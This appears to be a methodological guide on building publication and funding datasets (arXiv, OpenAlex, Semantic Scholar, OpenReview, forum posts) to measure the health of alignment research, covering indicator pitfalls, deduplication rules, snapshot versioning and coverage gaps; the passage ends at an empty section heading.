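# Building publication and funding datasets to measure the health of alignment research

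## What a health indicator is and what data it needs

A health indicator is a number that an analyst computes from records of papers, authors, citations and grants to tell whether a field is producing knowledge that others can use or is only getting bigger. Similar measures are used in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, their authors and the citations between them. Librarians used bibliometrics to find papers, and historians used it to trace how science grew. *The Use of Multiple Indicators in the Assessment of Basic Research* (Martin, 1996) describes how a group at the University of Sussex began using it in the late 1970s to study what Britain had gained from funding a handful of large research centres, which took about half of what the Science and Engineering Research Council spent on science.

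Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. AI safety research is a wider category. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats alignment as a core part of the safety agenda, but not all of it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) opens with risk assessment, including secure infrastructure for evaluating systems, before it turns to building trustworthy ones. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes counts of research by topic, lists alignment with human values as one of ten safety topics, alongside explainability, robustness and undesired bias. Researchers disagree about what counts as alignment research, and every later number depends on the definition an analyst chooses.

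### Growth without results

Psychiatric genetics shows that a field can grow for decades around findings that don't hold up. From the 1990s, researchers picked genes they had biological reasons to suspect, such as one that helps transport the brain chemical serotonin, and tested whether people with a certain variant had more depression. Thousands of investigations followed over 25 years, and one paper had more than 8,000 citations by July 2018. Then *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) tested 18 of the most studied genes in data on 621,214 people. As a set, these genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

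Counts of papers and citations did not reveal this, but the data needed for a warning existed about a decade before the large test. Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 that looked for genes acting together with life events. In that literature, 96% of new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of attempts to repeat a finding. The median study had 345 participants, but reliably detecting even the strongest single variant from a later search of the whole genome would take about 34,100. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, found more than 1,500 articles and described the work on candidate genes as "many publications but few robust findings".

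Matthew Keller, the senior author of the large test, said in CU Boulder's *Do 'depression genes' exist?* (2019) that geneticists had known for years that the approach was flawed, while researchers in psychology and other fields kept publishing.

Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, offer a model of why a community may fail to correct itself. Each scientist follows either a better theory or a worse one, and nobody knows which is which. Tenured scientists train students in their own theory, and a tenured scientist drawn at random then decides whether each student gets tenure. On merit alone, evaluators reject a follower of the better theory with probability α and a follower of the worse theory with the higher probability 1 − β, which Akerlof and Michaillat call the power of the science. Evaluators also lean towards their own camp, with a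 strength ε between 0 and 1. The better theory wins from any starting point only if

1 − β ≥ α + ε/(1 + ε).

Suppose evaluators would reject 40% of better-theory candidates and 50% of worse-theory candidates on merit, and ε is 0.2. The right-hand side is then about 0.57, so the condition fails and the outcome depends on how many tenured scientists hold the better theory at the start. Under the model's formula for the tipping point, the better theory dies out if that share is below 22%. Only evidence that separates the two theories more sharply can prevent this.

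The model is simple, with two theories and nobody ever changing sides, and it proves only that such a trap is possible. Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate it with bloodletting and radical mastectomy, cases they chose because they fit. The model still gives a reason to distrust a poll of a field's own members, since their judgement of one another is what has gone wrong. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) adds a simpler reason. In what Ioannidis calls a null field, where there is nothing true to find, the size of the reported effects measures only the bias of the people reporting them, and those people will probably resist this conclusion after spending their careers in the field.

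Having more teams study the same question does not necessarily make a significant result more reliable. Ioannidis imagines a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten matter. One significant result from a single team raises the chance that a given variant matters from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. If ten teams run similar searches and one gets a significant result, the chance is only 1.5 in 10,000.

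### Who would act on a warning

A funder would use a health indicator when deciding whether to renew a programme or move the money elsewhere. Martin explains that peer review is fairly good at choosing between new areas but much worse at spotting declining ones. This mattered little while research budgets rose by 5 to 10% a year, because the increase paid for new areas. Under a flat budget, funders have to cut something before they can support anything new. A research manager faces a similar choice on a smaller scale, between expanding a team and moving its members to another method. A doctoral student picking a topic commits several years to it, usually with less information than a funder or manager has.

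A false alarm can also mislead all three. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its successive theories predict new things and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they do not. In *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, Branahl (2024) adds a third state, using examples from fundamental physics. A stagnant programme has gone a long time without empirical success, but no rival is doing better, the obstacle lies outside the programme (such as an experiment nobody can afford), and the questions still matter enough for people to keep working on them. A count of confirmed predictions would be zero for both stagnant and degenerating programmes, but a funder should probably keep supporting the stagnant one and stop supporting the degenerating one.

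Telling them apart requires people who know the work. The *Leiden Manifesto for Research Metrics*, written by five experts led by Diana Hicks and Paul Wouters, objects to research evaluation that relies on data at the expense of expert judgement. A low reading is best treated as a reason to commission a closer look.

Health indicators also warn of problems only after a delay. Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros (2026), in *Growth of global science*, caution that trends across the whole of science lag behind events and make poor early-warning indicators of change at lower levels. Computing the numbers for one small field keeps its problems from being hidden in the world total, but doesn't remove the months or years between an experiment, its publication and someone else's use of it.

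### Size and progress

Martin distinguishes scientific activity, production and progress. Activity means the people, funding and equipment that go into research. Production means the results that come out, mostly as papers. Progress means the substantive contribution those results make to knowledge. A count of papers measures production tolerably well but progress badly, because it weights all papers equally when most add very little and a few add a great deal. Promotion rules and local publishing habits also raise or lower the count, and Martin warns against assuming that these effects cancel out in a large sample.

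*Empirical analysis of recent temporal dynamics of research fields* (2022), a study of publication counts in chemistry, treats the number of papers as a good proxy for knowledge generated, on the grounds that modern scientists publish what they find. That may work in a field where most papers hold up, but it fails for research on depression genes, where paper counts would have shown 25 years of accumulating knowledge even though most of the findings did not hold up.

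Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, tested whether publishing more papers speeds up progress, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared each subject's ranking of its 50 most-cited papers with the ranking a year later. The predicted correlation between the two rankings is 0.25 in a subject publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one publishing 100,000, so the most-cited papers change less in larger subjects. Over the same range, the predicted share of new papers that displace earlier work, as measured by citation patterns, falls from 49% to 13%. Chu and Evans concede that they cannot rule out other causes, and a stable list of classics might be a list of correct results. Their data make it hard to read growth as progress but do not establish that growth causes stagnation, although *The Gerontocratization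 of Science* (2024) presents a model in which very fast growth can do so without any other factor.

Dividing one measure of size by another does not produce a measure of progress. Tijssen and colleagues found that publications per researcher rose from 2.0 in 2000 to 3.3 in 2021, but they could not say how much of the rise came from better working methods and how much from pressure to publish.

Measures of progress track what happens to a result after publication. One is use by others, which means that people outside the group, and preferably outside the field, build on the result. Another is replication, which means that another team repeats the work and gets the same answer. A third is whether a problem has been closed, so that the field can stop working on a question it had set itself. Each of these can mislead. For example, citations are the usual evidence of use, but the most famous depression-gene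 paper had thousands of them and its finding did not hold up.

Martin recommends combining several imperfect indicators with extensive expert interviews and checking whether they agree, as they did when the Sussex group compared radio observatories, optical telescopes and particle accelerators. Few analysts took this advice. Of the 121 empirical papers he sampled from the journal *Scientometrics*, 49 used a single indicator.

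### From records to a number

Take an invented field, research on frost-proof mortar, with ten papers over two years and two grants.

An analyst begins by collecting records. A search of publication databases for "mortar" and "cold" returns 15 records, which cover eight of the field's ten papers. The other two papers are reports on a builders' association's website, which the databases do not index.

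The analyst next merges duplicates. Researchers often post a preprint, a version made public before peer review, and later publish the same work in a journal or at a conference. Each version can have its own digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that identifies a document online, so the analyst compares titles and authors as well as DOIs. Three of the 15 records are second copies, which leaves 12 papers.

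The analyst has to decide which of the 12 papers belong in the corpus, the set of papers that the study will count. Four of them are about artillery. Suppose a simple classifier accepts any paper with "frost" in its title, and this gives five papers, four about frost-proof mortar and one about firing mortars from frozen ground. Precision is the share of accepted papers that are relevant, here four out of five, or 80%. Recall is the share of relevant papers that the classifier accepts, here four out of ten, or 40%. An analyst who checked the classifier only against the 12 collected papers would put recall at four out of eight, because that check leaves out the two missing reports.

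With so few papers, the analyst can read everything, discard the artillery papers and add the two reports by hand. ETO works with far too many papers for that, so it had staff label a sample and trained a classifier on their labels. It describes the resulting totals as estimates.

Data on authors and institutions lets us distinguish a colleague's citation from a stranger's. ETO's *Documentation* describes a workable rule that counts a paper once for every organisation its authors list on it, even if an author has since moved. A joint paper by two mortar laboratories therefore counts for both, so the laboratories' totals can add up to more than ten.

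The funding is harder to match to papers. The first grant, $300,000 in year one, paid for a named project, and three papers acknowledge the funder. The second, $500,000 in year two, went to one laboratory to spend as it chose, and no paper acknowledges it. The analyst can attribute $100,000 to each of the three papers. Beyond that, the records show only that $800,000 went into a field that produced ten papers.

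The analyst can now compute the indicators, counting citations for twelve months after each paper appears:

| | Papers from year one | Papers from year two |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4 | 6 |
| Authors | 5 | 9 |
| Grant money that year | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Citations from inside the field | 7 | 9 |
| Citations from outside the field | 2 | 0 |
| Findings another team has repeated | 1 | 0 |
| Problems closed | 0 | 0 |

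Every measure of size went up. Total citations held steady at nine, which hides the loss of all outside use.

Before reporting the decline to a funder, the analyst should test how much it depends on earlier choices. Both outside citations went to one paper, "Salt additives in lime mortar", which the "frost" rule would have missed. Under that rule, outside use would have been zero in both years, with no decline. The analyst should also run the same calculation on a field whose outcome is known, such as depression genes, to see whether the numbers would have changed early enough to inform funding decisions. For mortar, the numbers arrive late in any case, because the citation window for year two's papers closes at the end of year three, when the laboratory may well have spent the second grant.

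## Publication databases: arXiv, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and OpenReview

An analyst measuring the health of alignment research can collect most of the published papers from four databases. arXiv is a server where researchers post preprints. OpenAlex is an open index of research in every discipline, with links between papers, authors and institutions. Semantic Scholar, a search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, provides citation data and the full text of many papers. OpenReview hosts peer review for several machine learning conferences and keeps some of the papers they rejected.

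All four databases have gaps. A gap that stays the same size every year lowers the totals but leaves the trend roughly intact. When a gap grows or shrinks, the effect can be mistaken for a change in the research itself, and the gaps in both arXiv and OpenAlex have changed size since late 2025.

### arXiv

An arXiv record contains the paper's title, abstract, authors' names, primary subject category, any secondary categories and the date of every version. Analysts can download the records in bulk or request them through an application programming interface (API). *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) took records for the years up to 2018 from a bulk file and those for later years from the API.

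arXiv has no category for alignment. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) selected machine learning papers using eleven primary categories, including artificial intelligence, computation and language, and computers and society. Alignment papers fall into several of these, so filtering by category narrows the search, but a classifier is still needed to identify the alignment papers.

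Yearly counts should use the date of a paper's first version. The bulk file also gives the date of the last update, but counting by that date moves papers revised in a later year into that year, which exaggerates recent growth. The file has no field for institutions, so an analyst using arXiv alone cannot tell how many organisations work on alignment, or whether a paper's citations come from its authors' own laboratory.

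*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) looked up papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the three largest machine learning conferences, and found arXiv identifiers for about 80% of those from 2022 to 2024. If alignment researchers post to arXiv at the same rate, a corpus drawn only from arXiv misses about a fifth of the alignment papers these conferences accept. The share barely changed over the three years, so the gap has little effect on trends.

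On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that it would consider computer science review articles, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after they pass peer review at a journal or conference. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying that it receives hundreds of review articles a month, an influx it attributed partly to language models. arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

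Any count of alignment papers that spans that date has a break in it. Suppose researchers write 100 papers a month, of which 80 report new results and 20 are reviews or position papers. Before the change, all 100 could appear immediately. Afterwards, only the 80 can, while the other 20 wait months for a reviewer's decision and some never appear. The monthly count drops to 80 and then partly recovers, even though researchers are writing as much as before. The change probably affects alignment more than most of computer science, because arguments about which risks matter often take the form of position papers.

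Citation counts also shift, because a review usually cites many more papers than an experimental paper does. When fewer reviews appear on arXiv, other papers receive fewer citations from it. The months before the change include any machine-written surveys that got past the moderators, so they aren't a clean baseline either.

The best remedy is to label papers by type, use papers with new results as the main series, and plot reviews and position papers separately with the break marked. Some of the missing papers will appear elsewhere. For example, the Stanford Digital Repository has invited Stanford authors to deposit theirs and get a DOI immediately.

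### OpenAlex

After Microsoft announced in 2021 that it would retire its academic index, the nonprofit OurResearch built OpenAlex as a replacement and later renamed itself OpenAlex. The database draws on Crossref, which registers DOIs for publishers, and DataCite, which registers them for datasets and repositories. Each item is called a work, and its record can include a title, an abstract, a date, a source such as a journal, and a list of references. OpenAlex adds its own identifiers for authors and institutions, assigns topics automatically, and links works to funders and grants.

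In November 2025 OpenAlex launched Walden, a complete rewrite of its code base. Walden added 190 million works, including datasets and software, according to the launch note (OpenAlex, 2025). Most of these are in an optional "expansion pack" with poorer metadata. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, counted 271.3 million core works that month and another 192 million in the pack.

*Walden* (Haupka, 2026) compares a copy of the database from September 2025 with one from February 2026, including the expansion pack. For works published between 2018 and 2024, journal records rose by 1%, repository records rose by 540%, from 7.1 million to 45.4 million, and conference records fell by 42%, from 1.3 million to 0.8 million. These changes don't reflect new research, because both copies were compared over the same publication years.

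Such a change particularly affects counts of machine learning papers, because researchers in the field publish mainly at conferences and as preprints. A count of alignment papers with the source type "conference" might have shown a sharp fall in output, while a count of those with the type "repository" might have shown a sharp rise. Some conference papers probably lost their source type, since the number of records without one rose by 68%. It is safer to find papers by title, DOI or arXiv identifier and ignore the source type.

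OpenAlex still had gaps in its machine learning coverage after Walden. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (Lovakov and Sterligov, 2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAlex had 91 works from 2020 to 2025 for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, while Scopus, a commercial index, had 2,022. The papers may exist in OpenAlex as preprints, but a search by journal would miss nearly all of them.

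OpenAlex also changed its access rules. Since 13 February 2026, making more than a few test requests has required a free API key, and OpenAlex charges by type of request. Looking up a work by its DOI is free. A thousand requests for filtered lists cost $0.10, a thousand text searches $1, and a thousand PDF downloads $10. Each key comes with $1 of free use a day, enough to retrieve a million works through filters or 100,000 through searches at 100 works per request. An alignment corpus of 20,000 papers therefore costs nothing to assemble and about $200 to download in full text. The complete dataset also remains free to download, according to OpenAlex's *New Features and Usage-Based Pricing*.

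### Missing references and affiliations

Citation indicators depend on reference lists, and OpenAlex has none for most works. Borrego and Urbano found no references in 64% of core works. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (Alperin, Portenoy and colleagues, 2024) had found none in 67% of works published between 2000 and 2022 in a November 2023 copy of the database. Some of these documents never had a reference list, but Alperin and colleagues suspect that in most cases OpenAlex had no list to process.

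OpenAlex's reference data is more complete for well-documented papers. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (Culbert, Hobert and colleagues, 2024) compares 16.8 million papers that appear in all three databases. OpenAlex held 586 million references for them, against 725 million in Web of Science and 727 million in Scopus, or about 35 per paper against 43 in each of the others. Much of the difference arises because OpenAlex is designed to keep a reference only if it also indexes the cited work. When Culbert and colleagues counted only references of that kind in all three databases, the averages were similar.

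That design choice is a problem for measuring alignment research. If a paper cites a forum or company blog post that OpenAlex doesn't index, the citation is missing from the data. Informally published work will therefore look unused, however often people build on it.

The gaps are also uneven. In *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata*, Zhou, Liang and Acuna (2026) found that every reference was missing from 57% of articles from the Global South whose journals and institutions rank below the median in impact and prestige. Citation counts would therefore miss much of the use of alignment research in such articles. Missing references also distort the disruption index, a measure of whether a paper displaces earlier work.

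Filling the gaps creates a different problem, because the same papers have more citations in the newer copy even though nobody has cited them again. According to Haupka's figures, Walden added 16.5 million references to Elsevier's articles from 2018 to 2024 and raised the reference count for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers by 15%.

Borrego and Urbano report that 40% of core works lack abstracts, partly because several large publishers do not deposit them with Crossref. These missing abstracts weaken any classifier that uses abstracts and lower recall more for some publishers than for others.

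Missing affiliation data caused the worst false trend. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) examined 13.5 million journal articles from 25 publishers. In the September 2025 copy, OpenAlex had identified an institution for 95% of articles from 2023 but only 61% of those from 2025. In the first Walden copy, the figures were 84% and 54%, and only 6.3% for Elsevier's 2025 articles. Jahn attributes the decline to publishers that send no affiliations to Crossref and to faults in the switch to Walden. Crossref's *Insights from a roundtable on author affiliation metadata* reports that only one in three journal articles from 2023–2024 has affiliations. An analyst counting the institutions active in alignment at the end of 2025 could have wrongly concluded that the field was shrinking to a few centres.

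OpenAlex has since repaired much of the damage. Its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that it restored institution identifiers for about 20 million works. Later that year, Lovakov and Sterligov compared the records of 200 German institutions in 630 leading journals and found that OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers than Scopus. The shortfall was 8.2% for 2024 and 6.6% for 2025, so the latest year no longer showed a collapse. The two databases also ranked the institutions almost identically (correlation 0.993).

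On this evidence, rankings of institutions are fairly reliable, but absolute counts are somewhat low. However, Lovakov and Sterligov included only journals for which both databases held about the same number of papers, so we can infer little about conferences and preprints from their results. Affiliation data is much less complete for Chinese journals. *Beyond openness* (2025) found that 68% of these journals' articles in OpenAlex had affiliation text and 44% had an identified institution. Any estimate of China's share of alignment research based on OpenAlex's affiliation data will therefore be too low.

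### Authors split in two or merged into one

OpenAlex assigns author identifiers by algorithm, which can split one person's papers between several identifiers. Borrego and Urbano found the economist Claudia Goldin's work under three profiles. The algorithm can also merge several people into one identifier. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found 19,030 publications listed under one author named Xiaohong Chen.

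Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, measured both mistakes in an OpenAlex release from October 2026. To measure splitting, he matched OpenAlex's identifiers to the staff records of 30 institutions and found that 35.1% of the matched researchers had more than one identifier. To measure merging, he selected researchers whose list of papers in ORCID, a registry that researchers maintain themselves, exactly matched their profile in Dimensions, another index. OpenAlex credited 39.2% of them with more papers than the matching lists and 23.3% with fewer. Random errors should make these two figures similar, while merged profiles would produce more researchers with too many papers than with too few.

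Porter works for Digital Science, which sells Dimensions, and parts of the design favour his employer's product. The merging test includes only researchers whom Dimensions gets right, although when he reversed the test, Dimensions exceeded the agreed count for only 12.9%. Some of the institutions' staff records draw on Dimensions, and apparently none draw on OpenAlex. Porter also counts 137,947 OpenAlex identifiers that each span more than 40 institutions, and he takes each to be several people merged into one. Some may be single people with wrong affiliations, since Borrego and Urbano found eight false past institutions on one of their own profiles and eleven on the other. The comparison between the two products should be treated with some caution, but errors in OpenAlex are clearly common.

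Splitting one researcher's papers across several identifiers does the most harm to counts of newcomers, which are a natural sign of whether a field is attracting people. Porter followed researchers with reliable profiles in Dimensions and checked where OpenAlex put their new papers. OpenAlex attributed 79% of the papers to the same person. It put two thirds of the rest under identifiers created in or after November 2025, so about one new paper in seven would look like the work of someone who had just entered the field. Splitting also makes some self-citations look like citations from other researchers, which inflates measures of outside use.

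Merging different people into one profile has the opposite effects and mostly affects common names. Because names cluster by country, it biases comparisons between countries. OpenAlex split about 3.2 million merged profiles in early 2026, before Porter's test, so his figures cover only the merged profiles that remained. The alignment field is small enough for an analyst to check names by hand, starting with the most prolific authors and everyone OpenAlex lists as new.

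### Semantic Scholar and OpenReview

Semantic Scholar is most useful for its citation graph, which shows which papers cite which and is available through an API or as a bulk download. For many citations, it includes the surrounding sentence and a label for whether the citing paper used the work as background, as a method or as a result to compare against. This context helps separate papers that build on a finding from papers that only mention it. Semantic Scholar also offers the full text of openly available papers, from which an analyst can recover the references to blogs and forum posts that OpenAlex drops. Its data on authors' institutions are patchy, so it cannot replace OpenAlex for counting organisations.

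An analyst can also use the citation graph to gather a corpus without keywords, by starting with a few papers that certainly belong, adding everything they cite and everything that cites them, and screening the results. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* built its corpus this way. The method misses papers with no citation links to the others, so the corpus will understate the share of papers that nobody uses. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports this gap for preprints that nobody has cited yet. It also found that every index it tried was slow to add recent preprints, which makes publication counts for the latest months too low.

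OpenReview is the only one of the four databases that records rejections. An entry can include the submission, the reviews and scores, the decision and links to the authors' profiles, where authors list their employment history with dates. Analysts can download all this through an API. For ICLR, the public record includes rejected papers, so an analyst can compare how many alignment papers researchers submitted with how many the conference accepted. A count of published papers would miss a doubling in submissions if acceptances stayed flat.

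NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper only if its authors agree, so comparing rejection rates between the two conferences would mostly measure this difference in policy. Authors also resubmit rejected papers elsewhere, sometimes several times, and each attempt creates a new entry. OpenReview has no citation data and covers only the venues that use it.

### Merging duplicates

A single alignment paper can appear in all four databases, and it can appear twice in OpenAlex if the preprint and the conference version are treated as separate works. Unless these duplicate records are merged, the paper count will be too high and each paper's citations will be split across several records.

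Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) maintain the *Merged Academic Corpus*, which combines OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, arXiv and two other sources into more than 280 million articles. Licences prevent them from releasing the corpus, but they have published a full set of rules for combining the sources, which anyone can apply.

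The program first normalises titles and abstracts by removing accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces. It then sets aside every record whose title, abstract or DOI occurs more than ten times, because generic titles cause false matches. It treats two of the remaining records as the same article if they meet any one of three conditions, and it never counts two empty fields as a match:

1. They agree on at least two of four fields: title, abstract, list of references and DOI.
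2. They agree on one of those four fields and also on either the year or the authors' last names.
3. They have the same year, and their combined titles and abstracts have nearly identical simhash values. A simhash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from every run of three characters in a text, so that similar texts get similar fingerprints. The rule allows differences in at most two places.

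A hypothetical preprint from October 2024 appears at a conference in April 2025 under a new title. Its reviewers asked for four more references.

| Field | Preprint | Conference version | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Do chatbots flatter their users? | Measuring flattery in language models | No |
| Abstract | 150 words | The same 150 words | Yes |
| References | 40 | 44 | No |
| DOI | From arXiv | None | No |
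| Year | 2024 | 2025 | No |
| Last names | Okafor, Lindqvist, Rao | Okafor, Lindqvist, Rao | Yes |

The first condition fails because, of the fields it compares, only the abstract matches. The second holds because the abstract and the last names both match, so the program merges the records.

The records only just match, though. If the revision had also changed one sentence of the abstract, none of the four main fields would match and the second condition would fail. The third would fail too, however small the edit, because the years differ. If the revision had kept the abstract but added a fourth author, the last names would no longer match and the records would again stay separate. They would also stay separate if one database lacked the abstract, and 51% of articles in the corpus have none.

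These failures depend partly on the conference's schedule. Researchers submit to ICLR in the autumn for a conference the following spring, so the two versions of a paper usually carry different years. NeurIPS takes submissions in spring and meets in December, so the two versions usually share a year, which gives them an extra chance to match. A field that moved from NeurIPS to ICLR would seem to grow a little for this reason alone.

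The rules can also merge different papers. The program removes numbers from titles, so "Part 1" and "Part 2" of a series by the same authors end up with identical titles and last names, which meets the second condition. Successive editions of an annual survey also meet it if the team stays the same.

For a corpus of a few thousand alignment papers, an analyst can match versions of the same paper more reliably by using identifiers as well as titles. Semantic Scholar's record of a conference paper often includes the arXiv identifier, which links the versions even if their titles differ. Authors can also add the published version's DOI to their arXiv record. A person can check the remaining possible matches, such as pairs with similar titles and at least one shared author.

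After merging, the analyst has to choose which details to keep. ETO takes the title and abstract from the latest version and the year from the earliest, so the example becomes "Measuring flattery in language models", 2024. If sources disagree about the venue, ETO keeps the name that comes last in alphabetical order. This rule keeps "International Conference on Learning Representations" over "arXiv", but it drops "Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems", the formal title of the NeurIPS proceedings, in favor of "arXiv". A count by venue would therefore list some NeurIPS papers under arXiv.

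The choice of publication year matters more. OpenAlex generally uses the earliest date on which a paper appeared, whereas Scopus uses the date of the formal issue. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) found that OpenAlex and Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, gave different years for 162 of 463 papers. The study counts these as OpenAlex errors, but some may come from the same difference in dating convention. For a fast-moving field, the earliest date is better, provided the analyst uses it for every paper.

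### Why a study must name its snapshot

A snapshot is a dated, frozen copy of a database. Without one, nobody can repeat a calculation, because the records keep changing, even for papers published years ago. In *changing counts of papers linked to institutions?*, Sterligov (2025) ran the same OpenAlex query three times to count the papers that the Technical University of Munich had published in particular journals in 2020. For one journal, the count was 14 in June 2025, 3 in early November and 14 again on 10 November. For another, it went from 25 to 18 and back to 25.

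An analyst cannot reconstruct the earlier state of OpenAlex. Porter found that OpenAlex had reset most of its records' creation dates in October 2025, which could otherwise have shown what the database held at a given time. OpenAlex's tool for comparing old and new data also went offline within weeks of the Walden launch.

Licensed sources can also disappear from a dataset. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), explains that ETO dropped Web of Science from its corpus in October 2025, removing about 7% of its publications. Some national counts also fell because ETO had corrected its affiliation data. Differences between figures from before and after the update would therefore partly reflect changes to the dataset rather than changes in research output.

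Every year in a trend should therefore come from the same snapshot, though the most recent years may still be less complete. In Haupka's comparison, the count of journal articles from 2018 was almost the same in both copies, but the count from 2024 rose by 3.2% in five months. ETO advises treating the most recent two years as possibly incomplete. An analyst can estimate the effect for alignment by applying the same definition to two snapshots and measuring how much the counts for the latest years rise.

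Porter's study documents its data versions well, naming the OpenAlex release of 14 October 2026 and giving a release or observation date for every other source. An alignment study should also state its exact queries, the version of any classifier, and whether it included the expansion pack, and publish the list of works it counted. OpenAlex now issues snapshots daily, so choosing one is easy. Lovakov and Sterligov used the live API so that anyone could rerun their code cheaply, and they accept that a second run will not give identical numbers.

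### An AI safety flag for OpenAlex

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) keeps its full corpus closed but publishes its labels in the *Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex*, a free dataset with one row for every OpenAlex work. Each row gives the work's OpenAlex identifier, the language of its title and abstract, and flags for subjects such as robotics, cybersecurity and AI safety. ETO updates the dataset monthly. One version that CSET posted on the research repository Zenodo is a 1.9-gigabyte archive of text files.

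To use the overlay, an analyst downloads a version of it and an OpenAlex snapshot from about the same date, joins them on the identifier, and keeps the works whose AI safety flag is true. The result is a list of AI safety papers with their authors, institutions and references. The flag comes from ETO's classifier, so the analyst does not need to train one.

The flag is true if the model classified the work as relevant to AI safety, false if the work is about AI but not safety, and null if the safety model never ran because an earlier model had not identified the work as AI research. The earlier model runs only on works from 2010 onwards with a title or abstract in English. The files leave out null values, so a program that doesn't check for this may treat a missing flag as false. Safety's share of AI research is the number of true works divided by the total number of true and false works.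 Including the nulls would compare AI safety with all of science.

This two-step design misses some alignment papers. A philosophy paper on what it means for a machine to share human values may fail the first model's test for AI research, in which case the second model never processes it. ETO's definition of AI safety is also much wider than alignment, so the analyst needs a further filter. The overlay labels OpenAlex works rather than merged articles, so a preprint and its conference version can both be flagged true, and the analyst has to merge them before counting.

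## Forum posts, lab reports and research that is never published

Publication databases mostly cover papers, but alignment researchers also publish forum posts, company blog articles and institute reports. An analyst has to collect most of this grey literature (research made public outside journals, conferences and preprint servers) separately. Companies also do research that they publish late or never, and an analyst can only estimate how much.

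A dataset that excludes forum posts would miss a lot of alignment research. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents named the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, as their main platform for sharing research. The survey may have reached forum users more easily than other researchers, and publishing habits may have changed since.

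### Collecting forum posts

The Alignment Forum runs on the same software as LessWrong, and its posts also appear there, so one collection can cover both. LessWrong offers an API that returns lists of up to 100 posts per request, as well as the text, comments and tags of individual posts. Analysts can also use GraphQL, a query language that lets them specify which fields to retrieve. *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* explains how to write these queries for LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where some alignment researchers post.

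A post's record includes its title, text, author, date, tags, word count and number of comments. It also includes the number of votes and the karma, a score that readers' votes raise or lower. Readers keep voting and authors can edit their posts, so an analyst should save a dated copy.

Posts normally have no DOI, but each has a 17-character identifier in its web address. The identifier is the same on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong, a site that displays the same posts in a different format, so an analyst can use it to remove duplicates. Posts also lack a reference list and a field for the author's employer. An analyst has to build the list from the links in the text and look up each author's employer by hand, which fails for some pseudonyms.

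LessWrong lets authors put AI-written text in a labelled block that names the model. An analyst can leave these blocks out of word counts, although unlabelled AI text will remain.

### An early corpus and its successors

For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts through GreaterWrong and 707 alignment papers from arXiv. For the papers, they started from a bibliography compiled in early 2020 and added more papers by hand, accepting only clear cases.

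The researchers' first chart showed alignment papers on arXiv falling in the latest years while forum posts grew rapidly. They suspected that their collection had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the non-alignment papers they cite, and ran it on every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence category. With the newly found papers included, arXiv output also rose rapidly. Research had seemed to be moving from arXiv to the forums because the forum data was more up to date.

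Kirchner and colleagues also grouped the posts and papers by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. One of the five groups, labelled "alignment foundations", covers attempts to define the basic concepts formally. Relatively few researchers had written this work, and most of it was on the Alignment Forum, so a corpus limited to arXiv would have missed most of the subfield. The team's summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, lists differences in formatting between posts and papers as a remaining source of bias, which makes the boundaries between the groups less certain.

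Volunteers at StampyAI, a project that answers questions about AI safety, maintain the successor to this corpus. Their *AI Alignment Research Dataset* has 14,271 records from forums, arXiv, company blogs, newsletters and video channels. It includes only selected posts from LessWrong, and much of the rest is commentary or teaching material, so an analyst should filter by source before counting records.

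The downloadable copy of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* is also old. In one saved copy of its file history, the latest upload was already nine months old. In 2026 a maintainer confirmed that the dataset copy was out of date and recommended collecting the data again with the project's code. That code does not yet collect comments, where readers often point out errors. A plot of the old copy by year will show a false drop in alignment research after the last update, much like the one Kirchner and colleagues caught.

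The maintainer was commenting on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 post that introduces a newer database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its author started with about 350 papers, collected about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's model Claude to pick out those about AI safety. This method finds few forum posts, and the author has since started adding them with StampyAI's code.

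### Deciding what to count

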